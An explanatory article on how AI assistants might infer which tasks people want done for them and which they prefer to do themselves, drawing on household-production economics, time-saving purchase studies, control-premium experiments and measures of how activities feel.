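# Inferring which tasks people want automated and which they want to keep doing

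## Wanting a task done and wanting to do it

Inferring which tasks a person wants automated means working out, from what they ask for and how they live, which activities they want done for them and which they would rather do themselves. Economists have worked on a related problem since at least the 1930s, when they tried to decide which hours spent at home count as work. AI assistants, which write text, book travel or run errands online at a user's request, have given the problem a new form. An assistant often has little to go on besides the request, and the same request can reflect different wishes.

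Suppose a woman types "help me with my speech for my brother's wedding." Her request gives no indication of whether she wants the speech written for her or wants to write it herself. She may want five minutes of decent text by Friday. Or she may want to spend the week before the wedding going back over thirty years of shared history as she writes, and would like a second opinion on her draft.

The outcome value of writing the speech is what she gains from having a good one, whoever writes it. The process value is what she gains or suffers from the writing itself. It includes three evenings of happy remembering or three evenings of dread, so it can be negative. A hand-off, or delegation, means letting an AI system do all or part of a task. If the system does the job well, the person keeps the outcome value but gives up the process value, which is a loss if they would have enjoyed the work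 and a relief if they would have hated it.

Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, build on an older version of this distinction. In the 1980s the economist F. Thomas Juster and his coauthors wrote of "process benefits," and their example was house painting: how much someone likes or dislikes the painting is one thing, and how satisfied they are with a freshly painted house is another. Before that, in Gary Becker's well-known 1965 model of the household, cooking mattered to the cook only through the meal. Krueger and colleagues write a person's well-being over a day as a sum over its episodes, here working, cooking, eating and working again:

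U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + t₃v₃ + t₄v₄

Each t is the length of an episode and each v is the average benefit per hour during it. The cooked meal raises v₃ because it makes the eating better. If a caterer cooks instead, v₃ can stay the same, while the benefit from whatever the person does with the free time replaces t₂v₂. So a mildly pleasant task may still be worth handing over if the person has something better to do with the time, and a mildly tedious task may be worth keeping if they don't.

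The sum relies on the assumption that the benefit from one activity does not depend on the time a person gives to the others. Krueger and colleagues mention exercise as a likely exception, since a workout may lift someone's mood for the rest of the day. A wedding speech looks like another exception. Delivering it probably feels different to a speaker who wrote it, and the brother may hear it differently too. Part of the result then exists only if she wrote the speech herself. Because handing off the writing would remove that part, it belongs with process value, even though it appears after the writing is over.

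### Four wishes behind one request

Most requests fall between wanting the result and wanting to do the work, and an assistant has to distinguish four wishes. A woman with a speech to write may want to hand the task over, supplying some names and facts and getting back a finished speech. She may want to write it herself but faster, making every choice while the assistant takes dictation, fixes the spelling and finds words she can't think of. She may want help with only some parts, leaving the assistant to outline the speech and cut it to length while she writes the stories and jokes. Or she may want to write it without any help.

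It is easy to confuse wanting to finish a task faster with wanting help on parts of it. A writer in a hurry may still want to do every part of the job herself, just more quickly. A ready-made outline is no use to her, though it would delight someone who dreads outlining and likes the writing that follows.

People who want to work unaided seldom say so to an AI system, because they have no reason to ask it for anything. Their preference matters most with a proactive assistant, an AI system that offers or takes action without waiting for a request each time. An email program that drafts a condolence note before the user has typed a word may be doing something the user wanted to do alone.

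Some evidence suggests that people make this distinction themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks and invited them to describe how they would want an AI system to do each one. In about a quarter of the usable answers, people wanted the system both to carry out work on its own and to assist them with it. One respondent wanted it to find and coordinate times for an appointment, then ask before confirming any. The question went only to people who had already accepted some AI involvement, so the answers cannot show how many would rather work unaided.

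### Reid's third-person test

The best-known formal rule for sorting household activities comes from the economics of housework. National accounts, the source of figures such as gross domestic product, leave out most unpaid cooking, washing and child care. Economists who wanted to count this work needed a way to separate it from leisure. In her 1934 book *Economics of Household Production*, Margaret Reid proposed that an activity is production if the household could pay someone else to do it, and consumption if a person has to do it themselves to satisfy their own need, as with eating or sleeping.

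This test is still in use. Eurostat's *Household Production and Consumption* (2003) states it as a single condition, that someone else could do the activity for you. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) asks whether someone would pay an outsider to do it. Child care counts because many parents pay for it, while watching television doesn't because people wouldn't pay someone to do it for them. The difference between "could" and "would" matters a good deal once a machine can do almost any piece of writing.

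The test is a useful first filter for an assistant. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) counts laundry, cleaning and meals as production, but not studying or exercise. That matches common sense, since people don't get fitter when someone else exercises for them. The result depends heavily on naming the activity properly. With coursework, for example, a student can pay someone to write an essay, but not to do the learning for them.

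But passing the test shows only that someone else could do a task, not that the person wants to give it up. Cooking for pleasure is the standard example. In the IZA World of Labor interview *Household production, what is it and how do we value it?*, the economist Leslie Stratton says that she spends far more time cooking than she needs to because she enjoys it, and that her brother repairs his own car for the same reason. Both tasks pass the test, since a restaurant could make the meal and a garage could fix the car. The National Research Council panel concedes the same point about a homeowner who replaces her own roof and enjoys the creative side of the job. It calls the line between production and consumption somewhat arbitrary but keeps the test as a reasonable guideline.

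The test also fails for writing to a friend. Under the Eurostat wording, a personal letter counts as production because a ghostwriter could write it. But the friend wants to hear from the writer, so a ghostwritten letter is not a substitute, however well it reads. Gershuny's refinement of the test in *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) handles this case fairly well. It counts an activity as work if one might pay a third party to do it without losing its "manifest" consequences, meaning the things people knowingly do it for. Hiring someone to write a personal letter loses those consequences, so writing one is not work under this definition.

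The refinement helps less with the Sunday cook. Gershuny treats the satisfaction of cooking as a "latent" consequence, an unconsidered by-product to be counted in separate accounts, because the third-party definition assumes that work is entirely instrumental. He also admits that his scheme ignores recreational shopping, such as window shopping or hanging out at the mall. This is a defensible choice for adding up a nation's output, but not for guessing what a particular cook wants, because on Sunday the satisfaction may be the whole reason for cooking.

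Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, makes a different objection, that the test relies on an unstated market standard, so unpaid activity counts as work only by comparison with something people buy and sell. Stratton points out that the chance to buy a substitute varies a great deal between countries and over time. Together, these points mean that the verdict on a task can change while everyone's wishes stay the same. A cheap program that writes passable speeches moves speechwriting further onto the production side, even though the woman with the brother wants the same thing as before. The same caution applies to AI exposure, a modern estimate of whether AI could do a task or greatly speed it up, because it measures feasibility and not whether anyone would welcome the change.

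### One task, different occasions and different parts

Any rule that sorts activities by name is also too coarse. Cooking at half past six on a Tuesday, with two hungry children and a meeting at eight, has little in common with cooking on a Sunday afternoon with the radio on. A person can love cooking and still sincerely want dinner made for them on that Tuesday. In *The Joy of Cooking?*, Bowen, Elliott and Brenton argue against the idea that better food simply requires a return to the kitchen, citing the time pressure, the need to save money and the burden of pleasing everyone that mothers face there.

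People may also value some parts of a task more than others. The National Research Council's model account of a home-cooked meal includes the family's time spent on shopping, preparation and clearing up, and many keen cooks would happily give up scrubbing pans. Someone writing a wedding speech has to collect dates and stories, choose among them, find the words, cut the speech to length and rehearse it. She may treasure choosing the stories but resent cutting the speech. It is therefore more useful for an assistant to work out whether she wants to do a particular part of this speech herself this week than whether she likes writing in general.

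### What a correct inference would be correct about

Suppose the assistant concludes that the woman wants a finished speech, and writes one. Whether it judged correctly depends on what makes the answer right. That could be how she would have felt while writing the speech herself, what she says beforehand, what she chooses, or what she would endorse after seeing how things turned out and thinking it over.

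Feelings during a task are the most direct record of process value. Experience sampling records them by prompting people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. Because these prompts are a nuisance, *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) introduced a method in which people reconstruct the previous day activity by activity and report how each one felt. Answers from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling.

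Researchers usually use rating scales to record what people say beforehand. Juster had people rate how much they enjoy an activity from zero to ten, and told them he was interested in whether they liked doing it, regardless of its importance. Wheeler and colleagues asked a question closer to an assistant's problem. They had people rate their automation desire, which is how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from none to the entire amount, if it could do the task completely.

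Krueger and colleagues give several reasons why what people say about an activity can differ from how they feel while doing it. A person rating an activity in general tends to rely on beliefs about how much they ought to enjoy it. They may worry about looking like a bad parent if they admit that child care bores them. They also remember mainly the best and worst moments and the ending, and take little account of how long the activity lasted. Predictions can be wrong too, because people imagining a change focus on it more than they will once they are living with it. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people paralyzed by an accident were in a fairly good mood more than half the time within a month, which few would predict. Giving up a household task is a far smaller change, but a person imagining it may make the same mistake.

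What people do depends on their constraints as well as their preferences, so a record of their choices doesn't necessarily show which tasks they want to do. This limits even time diaries, which record everything a person did in a day and for how long. The National Research Council panel considers diaries more reliable than questions such as how many hours someone spent on child care last week. But a man whose diary shows him cooking every night may love it, or may be unable to afford anything else. Stratton includes social norms among the constraints. Women who grew up expecting to run a household may have come to prefer it, or may feel the expectation as an unwelcome limit, and their diaries could look identical. In her view, it is difficult, if not impossible, to separate preferences from actions.

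No instrument measures what a person would endorse on reflection. The closest measure is a rating of how worthwhile an activity seems, as opposed to how pleasant. In *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, White and Dolan (2009) recorded people's thoughts about their activities as well as their feelings. They found that people considered work and time with children rewarding, though both were fairly low in pleasure. Commuting scored low on both pleasure and reward, according to a summary in The Psychologist. An assistant guided only by pleasure would therefore offer to take over childcare as well as commuting.

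The four standards can give different answers about the same speech. On Monday, the woman says she just wants it done. On Tuesday, she turns down the assistant's draft and starts her own, partly because her mother would be appalled to learn that a machine wrote it. She spends three miserable evenings on it, and a year later counts them among the best things she did for her brother. Handing the speech off on Monday would have been right by her words and feelings, but wrong by her choice and her later judgment.

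Her judgment on reflection has the strongest claim to be the target, because when she reflects she can consider how the evenings felt, what she had said and why she chose as she did. It is also the easiest standard to abuse, because nobody can observe it at the time and an assistant could excuse ignoring almost anything she told it by claiming she would eventually approve. Her feelings, words and choices are imperfect evidence, but someone can check them.

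At the first request, an assistant may have none of these records for the person it is serving. It has to start from a prior, the probability it assigns to a wish before it has evidence about that person. If nine in ten people who ask for help with an expense report want it done for them, 0.9 is a sensible prior for the next person who asks. Diaries, experience samples and ratings mostly describe groups, so they are most useful to an assistant for setting priors. But if people feel differently about cooking on Tuesdays and Sundays, a prior that averages over both may not fit either day.

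## What spending of time and money shows

If a household pays a cleaner every Friday, an assistant has some reason to think its members want someone else to do the cleaning. If one of them spends every Saturday gardening when an hour a month would keep the garden tidy, the assistant has some reason to leave the gardening to that person. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what such choices imply, provided the person had real alternatives.

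### The value of saving an hour

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats a household as a small factory that combines goods and time to make the things its members want. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening. In symbols, Zᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, Tᵢ), where Zᵢ is the thing people want, xᵢ the goods that go into it, Tᵢ the hours, and fᵢ the way they combine. Since a person could have worked during those hours, each one costs the wage they gave up. With a constant hourly wage w, the budget is:

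p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + w(T₁ + … + Tₙ) = V + wT

Here pᵢ is the price of the goods, V is income from sources other than work, and T is all the hours available. Becker calls the right-hand side full income, because it is what the person would have if they worked every hour. For someone who earns $20 an hour, seeing a three-hour play with a $30 ticket costs $90, because they also give up $60 in wages.

Becker's model explains why people shift toward activities that use more goods and less time when their pay rises. It can't explain why someone pays a tax preparer but not a gardener, because in the model an hour saved on either task is worth the same wage. Zeckhauser similarly objects in *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility* that Becker treats time mainly as a constraint rather than as the thing whose use people care about.

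In 1971 the economist Allan DeSerpa revised the earlier model to count the value people get from doing an activity as well as from its results. He also gave each activity a minimum time. A person can spend more than the minimum on a tax return, but can't finish it in less.

Suppose a woman chooses an amount Xᵢ of each good and a number of hours Tᵢ for the activity that goes with it. Her satisfaction, or utility, is U(X₁, …, Xₙ, T₁, …, Tₙ). She has limited money, limited time and a minimum time for each activity:

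P₁X₁ + … + PₙXₙ = Y

T₁ + … + Tₙ = T

Tᵢ ≥ aᵢXᵢ for each activity i

Pᵢ is the price of good i, Y is her income, T is her total hours, and aᵢ is the fewest hours that one unit of good i requires. If a tax return takes at least six hours, aᵢ is six for tax returns.

Each limit has a number that measures how much her utility would rise if the limit eased slightly. The number is λ for one more dollar, μ for one more hour overall, and κᵢ for needing one hour less to get the same result from activity i.

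Now suppose she spends one more hour on activity i. She gets the direct benefit of that hour, ∂U/∂Tᵢ, which is negative if she hates it. The extra hour also eases the minimum-time limit, which is worth κᵢ. In return she gives up an hour she could have used elsewhere, worth μ. At her best choice the two sides balance, since otherwise she would move some time from one activity to another:

∂U/∂Tᵢ + κᵢ = μ

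Rearranging this, and dividing by λ to turn utility into dollars, gives DeSerpa's result:

κᵢ/λ = μ/λ − (∂U/∂Tᵢ)/λ

The term on the left is the value of saving an hour in activity i. It equals μ/λ, the value of an hour as a resource to use elsewhere, minus process value per hour, the dollar value of spending the hour in the activity.

If she already spends more than the minimum, κᵢ is zero, because she can already cut back and gains nothing from a lower minimum. DeSerpa defined leisure as the activities for which κᵢ is zero. Transport economists have since used his breakdown to put a monetary value on faster journeys, as in *Measuring Benefits of Value of Time Using Observable Demand*.

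To illustrate the subtraction, suppose the woman values an hour spent on other things at $20. She values an hour of cooking at $15 and an hour of gardening at $20, while an hour of tax forms feels like losing $10.

| Activity | Value of an hour elsewhere | Value of an hour in the activity | Value of saving an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax forms | $20 | −$10 | $30 |
| Cooking | $20 | $15 | $5 |
| Gardening | $20 | $20 | $0 |

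She would pay up to $30 to avoid an hour of tax forms, which is more than an hour spent on something else is worth to her, because she also avoids the misery of doing them. She likes cooking but would still pay up to $5 to skip an hour of it. She would value an AI system that halves the minimum time for a tax return, but not one that does the same for weeding.

The zero for gardening applies only to the last hour, so an assistant would be wrong to infer that she wouldn't mind having all her gardening automated. Suppose she gardens for four hours a week, and the hours are worth $35, $30, $25 and $20 to her in turn, or $110 in all. If a robot did all the gardening, she could spend those four hours on other things, but they would be worth only $20 each, or $80 in all. She would be $30 worse off, even if the robot were free and the garden looked just as good.

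Even a perfect record of what she pays would give only the right-hand column of the table. A neighbor with little to do in the evenings might value an hour elsewhere at $5 and neither enjoy nor dislike cooking. Saving an hour of cooking is worth $5 to him too, so he would buy the same takeaways at the same prices as she does, even though she enjoys cooking. And if her job became less demanding, so that an hour elsewhere fell to $15, she would stop buying takeaways without liking cooking any more than before. To tell these cases apart, an assistant needs a separate measure of process value, such as ratings of how activities feel.

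### What happens when people buy time

The best-known research on spending to avoid chores is *Buying Time Promotes Happiness*, a 2017 paper by the psychologists Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues. They surveyed more than 6,000 adults in Canada, Denmark, the United States and the Netherlands (Whillans and Dunn, *To Promote Happiness, Choose Time Over Money*, Behavioral Scientist). People who spent money to save time were more satisfied with their lives. Whillans reports in *Exchanging cents for seconds* that the link held after controlling for income, age, gender, marital status and other spending on leisure.

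A survey like this can't rule out that satisfied people are just more willing to hire help, so the team also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends, to spend on something that would save them time on one weekend and on a material purchase on the other. Participants chose services such as meal delivery, cleaning and help with errands, and goods such as polo shirts and wine, according to MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017). Average positive emotion was 4.00 after the time-saving purchase and 3.71 after the material one, according to the blog post *UX Happiness Insights*. A drop in time pressure explained at least part of the difference.

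The experiment gives reasonable evidence that paying to escape a chore can improve someone's day. It gives weaker evidence about which chores people want to escape, because each person chose the chore. Some of the surveys have the same limit, since the researchers asked about paying for help with tasks people disliked. Nobody in these studies had to give up a task they enjoyed. The experiment also compared spending $40 to escape a chore with spending it on things like shirts and wine, not with keeping the money and doing the chore.

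Later results are mixed. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analyzed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan with a financial company, most of them living paycheck to paycheck. About 47 percent made time-saving purchases in a typical month, and they were happier than the rest, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. The link was not significant within any single income bracket. The survey question also counted taking a taxi instead of a bus and buying more expensive groceries at a closer shop, which save time without handing the task over.

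The most demanding test found that time-saving services improved well-being no more than cash or nothing at all. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, studied mothers in Kibera, a slum near Nairobi, who did around 40 hours of unpaid work a week on top of their paid jobs. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, another received cash of the same value, and a control group received nothing. The vouchers reduced the burden of unpaid work by 2.27 points on a scale where three meant "decreased a lot," compared with 0.67 for cash. But the 1,070 women who finished the study ended it with similar well-being, stress and conflict at home, regardless of group. For well-being, the data were 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. All three groups improved, including the control group, so the improvement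 can't be credited to the vouchers.

Wealth may account for some of the contrast with Vancouver. In *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life*, Stenlund, Guo and colleagues studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 to spend within three months. Time-saving purchases brought more happiness in the richer countries than in the poorer ones, but this estimate rests on only 71 such purchases, made by 34 people, out of more than 3,000 purchases in the study.

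This reluctance is the most consistent finding in the research. *Want to be happier?* (Whillans and Dunn, 2017) reports that only 2 percent of 98 working adults mentioned saving time when asked how they would spend a spare $40. Almost half of the more than 800 Dutch millionaires in a survey spent nothing on saving time in a typical month. In DeSerpa's model, a millionaire who pays for no help must find every hour of her chores either fairly pleasant or cheaper to do herself than to pay someone else to do. That is hard to believe of almost half the millionaires surveyed, so something besides the formula's two terms probably keeps people from paying.

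In the 2017 data, people who spent $100 to $200 a month on saving time were the most satisfied, and those who spent more were less satisfied, according to The Incidental Economist's *When Time is More Valuable than Money*. This may be because managing several helpers takes effort, or because people who outsource a great deal start to feel that they can't do anything for themselves. Both explanations are guesses, but the second would mean that handing off several tasks can cause a loss of process value that handing off any one of them would not.

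### Paying to keep control

People also give up money to keep control of a decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) set out to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from the money it brings. In their experiment, a principal could either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to an agent whose interests differed from hers. Before knowing what the agent would do, she stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate.

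At that effort level, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive to her, and each amounts to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The researchers later had the same people put a price on those lotteries with no decision attached. If she valued the lottery from delegating at $12 and the one from keeping control at $10, to use invented figures, she had demanded an extra $2 to give up the decision. Most people in the experiment put a positive value on control by this measure. Because the method compares each person's choices with her own attitude to risk, a general dislike of gambling can't explain the result.

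Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, gave people a simpler choice between betting on themselves and betting on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants were separately asked how likely they and their partner were to answer correctly. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average person was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets. Overconfidence does not explain the difference, because people's estimates would already reflect any tendency to overrate their own knowledge.

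People in both experiments paid to have the outcome depend on them, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed the work. One task was a quiz question and the other had principals choosing numbers in a laboratory, and few people would do either as a hobby. An assistant that sees someone refuse to hand off a task could therefore mistake a wish to control the result for enjoyment of the task. The woman who won't let an AI system book her holiday may find comparing flights tedious and still want to choose the flight.

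The difference matters because a small amount of control may be enough for some people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier research in which people refused to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly change its answer. Someone with that preference might accept a draft she can alter but not a finished product. Having a say in the menu would do little for the Sunday cook, who wants to spend the afternoon cooking.

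The premium is also fairly small. Most of the bets were the ones someone trying only to maximize their earnings would have made, and 15 percent is little compared with the gain from an AI system that does a job several times better or faster. But the stakes were low and the tasks impersonal, so people may well pay more to keep control of a wedding speech than of a quiz bet.

### Time use after households adopt AI

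AI tools lower the minimum time for many tasks at once, so their spread is something like a natural test of DeSerpa's formula. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) examines how ChatGPT changed the way people spent their time online, using web browsing data from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024.

Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, or may adopt it because something in their lives has changed, such as a job loss. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adoption using differences in what households had browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over, such as reference and homework sites, were more likely to adopt it later. Adoption sharply increased leisure browsing and raised its share of browsing time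 by about 30 percentage points. Time on "productive" sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed about the same. Using a model of how households divide their time, the researchers inferred that people had become 76 to 176 percent more efficient at productive tasks online.

Stanford University (2026) describes the productive tasks as chores, with job hunting, travel planning and shopping for laundry detergent as examples. This implies that people handed over what they disliked and spent the time on what they enjoyed. The data don't quite establish this, because a language model sorted the websites by their main purpose. Shopping and education counted as productive whether or not people enjoyed them, and some people enjoy planning a trip. The two largest sites in the productive group were Google and Amazon.

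Productive browsing also did not shrink. If each task took half as long and the total time stayed the same, people must have done about twice as much. Perhaps they caught up on useful tasks they had put off, or perhaps they liked some of the work once the tedious part was gone. The extra leisure must then have replaced other activities, such as time on mixed-use sites like YouTube, on phones or away from the screen. The study doesn't cover phones or offline activity, so it can't show whether anyone cooked or cleaned less. Its data also end in 2024, before AI agents that shop and book things online were widely used.

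Adoption is a poor guide to who wants help. Waikar (2026) notes in *The GenAI Divide* that younger and wealthier households are more likely to use ChatGPT at home, just as they were more likely to adopt earlier technologies. An older couple who have never tried it may dread their paperwork just as much.

### When spending is a poor guide

The simplest reason people don't buy help is that they can't afford it. In Kibera, having a single load of laundry done cost about 500 Kenyan shillings, more than three times the average daily wage, and 76.5 percent of the working women Whillans and West asked in a pilot study never paid for it. This is not evidence that they liked washing clothes by hand. DeSerpa's formula shows why, because it divides everything by λ, the value of an extra dollar. If two women hate laundry equally, but an extra dollar matters four times as much to one of them, that woman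 will offer only a quarter as much to avoid it. Spending data therefore understate how much work poor people want to hand over, and surveys of what people would pay for AI services have the same weakness. A cheap AI system could reveal a large demand that past purchases would not have predicted.

Whillans, Lee-Yoon and Dunn (2020), in *Service Provider Salience*, suggest that some people who can afford help don't hire it because they feel guilty about paying someone else to do a task they dislike. If so, a machine may remove the obstacle, since no other person has to do the task. Refusing to hire a cleaner for years would then be weak evidence that someone wants to keep cleaning.

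But some of the discomfort concerns the person's own image. Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness* describes busyness as a status symbol in North America, where people like to pretend they can do it all and women often come home from work to a second shift of housework. A woman who believes a good mother cooks may feel as guilty about a dinner made by a machine as about one made by a hired cook.

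The wording of an offer changes what people will pay. *No Time to Buy* (Trupia and Shaddy, 2025) compared offers to wait longer for a lower price with offers to pay more for a shorter wait, as ride-hailing companies make. People thought it less fair to be asked to pay to save time, and this affected the prices they would accept and their actual choices. Someone who turns down a $5 fee for faster service may be objecting to the fee, and might also have refused a $5 discount for slower service.

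Habit is harder to detect. Hiring help takes planning, and people tend to put it off because they expect to have more time later. Whillans told CNN (2017) that it takes "mental gymnastics" to accept that tomorrow will be as busy as today. Someone may have done their own taxes for 20 years without ever asking whether they wanted to. Becker thought his predictions would usually hold anyway, because even impulsive or habitual households tend on the whole to buy less of what becomes more expensive. That reasoning is fair for averages, so it supports using spending to set a prior for a large group, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether one man who has done his own taxes for 20 years prefers to do them or does them out of habit.

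The inference is weakest at work, where the employer decides what has to be done. Becker observed that firms usually control working time and households control the rest. An accountant who reconciles invoices for ten hours a week does so because her salary depends on it, whether she finds the work soothing or unbearable. Her use of AI is only slightly more informative than her hours. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that 51.8 percent used generative AI for work. It cut working time by 3.8 percent, and workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, so they evidently wanted some free time. But an accountant who takes a longer coffee break after using AI on the invoices may have used it there only because it happened to be good at them, and she might have preferred to keep the invoices and hand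 over the meetings.

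## How activities feel while people do them

Reports of how people feel during an activity or soon after it can help an assistant estimate the process value in DeSerpa's formula, which the assistant can't infer from spending alone.

### From a prompt or a diary to a rating

Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used experience sampling through Mappiness, a British phone app that alerted users at random moments. Users moved sliders to show how happy, relaxed and awake they felt, then reported whom they were with and where they were, and ticked what they had just been doing on a list of 40 activities. Because users rated their feelings first, thinking about the activity was less likely to affect the ratings. The researchers kept only answers that arrived within an hour of the alert, since a delay may depend on someone's mood or activity.

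The researchers compared each person's ratings during an activity with the same person's ratings at other times. Cheerful people may do more gardening, which would raise its plain average even if gardening had no effect on mood. If a man usually scores 70 out of 100 and scores 76 while gardening, the researchers attribute the extra six points to gardening. A regression makes this comparison for all users at once and separates the effects of activities that people ticked together.

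The day reconstruction method relies on memory but covers a whole day in one sitting. In *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, women divided the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they wrote down when it began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and rated feelings such as happiness, frustration and worry from zero to six. The researchers subtracted the average negative rating from the average positive rating to get net affect. They weighted it by the length of each episode, so three hours of cooking count for more than ten minutes.

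The women's diaries showed tiredness falling until about noon and then rising, the same V shape found in experience sampling. People might intuitively expect to get steadily more tired from morning to night, so the match suggests that the women were remembering their day and not just writing down what they believed about such days. But Krueger and colleagues knew of no experience-sampling data comparable enough to check the ratings of particular activities, which are the ratings an assistant would use.

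### Which activities feel best and worst

The 909 women in the 2004 study lived in Dallas or Austin. Researchers found 535 of them through driver's license records, and the rest were nurses, teachers and telemarketers. Sex, socializing after work and relaxing had the highest net affect, while working and commuting had the lowest.

Krueger and colleagues then adapted the method for the telephone, partly to develop questions for the American Time Use Survey, the government's national time diary. In 2006 they had 3,982 Americans describe the previous day and rate six feelings for three randomly chosen 15-minute periods of that day. The American Time Use Survey included a module on feelings in 2010, 2012 and 2013, and from March to December 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files*.

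The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to sample about 2,060 households a month for the 2021 round, the latest listed, and interview people aged 15 and over. Respondents rated their happiness, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness during an activity, and how meaningful it was. FlowingData's *When Americans Are Happiest* (2023) charts happiness for the 50 most common activities. Work stays near the bottom, eating and drinking around the middle, and socializing near the top. *COVID-19 and Subjective Well-Being in the United States* (2025) compares the 2021 ratings with those from 2013 to find out how the pandemic may have affected them.

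Bryson and MacKerron had far more data, with about 1.3 million responses from 20,946 British workers between August 2010 and September 2011. Sex raised happiness by 14.2 points out of 100, and going to the theatre, a dance or a concert raised it by 9.3. Work lowered it by 5.4 points, more than any of the other 40 activities except being sick in bed. The app's users were younger and richer than the British public, with a median household income about twice the national figure. Since richer people tend to have better jobs, Bryson and MacKerron thought work might look even worse in a representative sample.

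The table compares nine activities across three of these studies. The U-index in the third column is the share of time when people's strongest feeling is unpleasant.

| Activity | Texas diaries: net affect | Texas diaries: U-index | US phone survey: happiness (0 to 6) | UK app: change in happiness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socializing (after work, in Texas) | 4.15 | 7.3% | 4.74 | +6.4 |
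| Exercise | 3.85 | 8.8% | 5.09 | +8.1 |
| Watching TV | 3.65 | 9.5% | 3.91 | +2.6 |
| Cooking | 3.27 | 13.8% | 4.25 | +2.1 |
| Shopping | 3.23 | 15.7% | 4.11 | +2.7 |
| Housework | 2.99 | 16.1% | 3.77 | −0.7 |
| Child care | 2.99 | 19.9% | 4.59 | +4.1 |
| Working | 2.68 | 21.1% | 3.82 | −5.4 |
| Commuting (morning, in Texas) | 2.09 | 28.7% | 3.80 | −1.5 |

Across the studies, people felt worse during work, commuting and housework than during most other activities, and better when exercising or in company. The results differ most for child care. Krueger and colleagues suggest that people interviewed by phone may have thought more about the activity in general than about the quarter-hour they were asked to rate. The app's child care category also included playing with children, which is probably the most enjoyable part.

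Krueger and colleagues proposed the U-index partly because people use rating scales differently, so that one person's four may be another's six. An episode counts as unpleasant if its highest negative rating is above its highest positive rating, which depends only on how the person ranks their own feelings. Over n episodes, a person's U-index is:

U = (I₁h₁ + … + Iₙhₙ) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)

Here h is the length of an episode, and I is one if the episode was unpleasant and zero if it wasn't. A group's U-index is the average of its members' U-indexes. Suppose a woman cooks for an hour on Sunday, when her strongest feeling is happiness, and for half an hour on Tuesday, when her strongest feeling is frustration. Her U-index for cooking is 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent.

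The index shows differences that don't appear in an average. Child care and housework had the same net affect in Texas, but child care was unpleasant for more of the time, so it presumably had better moments too. Even the morning commute was unpleasant less than a third of the time, so a low rank doesn't mean that most people hate an activity. A drawback of the index's simplicity is that it counts mild irritation as much as despair.

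### Pleasure and worth

A prior based on pleasure alone would misjudge both television and child care. In *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, White and Dolan had 625 members of a German online panel reconstruct a day. They scored pleasure from ratings of feelings such as happiness, anxiety and impatience for the activity to end. They scored reward from six other ratings: how focused, engaged and competent people felt, and whether the activity was worthwhile, useful to other people and helpful for important goals.

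Compared with time with children, work was less pleasurable but more rewarding, while watching television and eating were more pleasurable but less rewarding. Cooking did not differ significantly on either score. The 2021 American module shows a similar split. In FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday*, caring for and spending time with others ranked highest for meaning, and relaxing and leisure ranked lowest. Work ranked near the middle, though it had the highest reward score in Germany, perhaps because the German scale also included focus and competence.

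Reward is still a poor measure of whether someone wants to do a task themselves. Ironing a child's school shirt is useful to the child whoever does it, so a high score for usefulness may reflect the value of the outcome, whereas feeling focused and competent depends on doing the work. The reward score adds these together, so an assistant can't use it to tell whether a parent would mind handing over the ironing. White and Dolan also acknowledge that people may call an unpleasant activity rewarding to justify the time they spent on it.

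Pleasure explained 39 percent of the variation in how satisfied people were with an episode, and reward explained another 7 percent. So an assistant should consider pleasure, but it shouldn't quickly assume that a low pleasure score means someone wants to be rid of an activity, particularly when the activity involves other people.

### Absorbed at work and wishing to be elsewhere

Work looks better in studies of flow, the absorbed state people can enter when a task is challenging and they have the skill for it. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 working adults for a week with experience sampling. The great majority of their flow experiences happened at work. Except for relaxation and motivation, the measures of how good an experience was depended more on whether people were in flow than on whether they were working.

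Scattered Thoughts' *notes on flow* (2016), a reader's notes on Csikszentmihalyi's 1990 book, reports that people had more flow per hour at work and more apathy in leisure, yet at work they wanted to be doing something else. The notes suggest that this is due to cultural conditioning, with people learning to expect work to be a burden and leisure to be the reward.

Stress may also partly explain why people are less happy while working. When Bryson and MacKerron controlled for how relaxed people felt, the effect of working on happiness shrank to about a tenth of its original size. They concluded that stress explains part of the effect, but that people would still rather be doing other things. The size of this reduction is hard to interpret because happiness and relaxation rise and fall together, so controlling for one removes much of the variation in the other.

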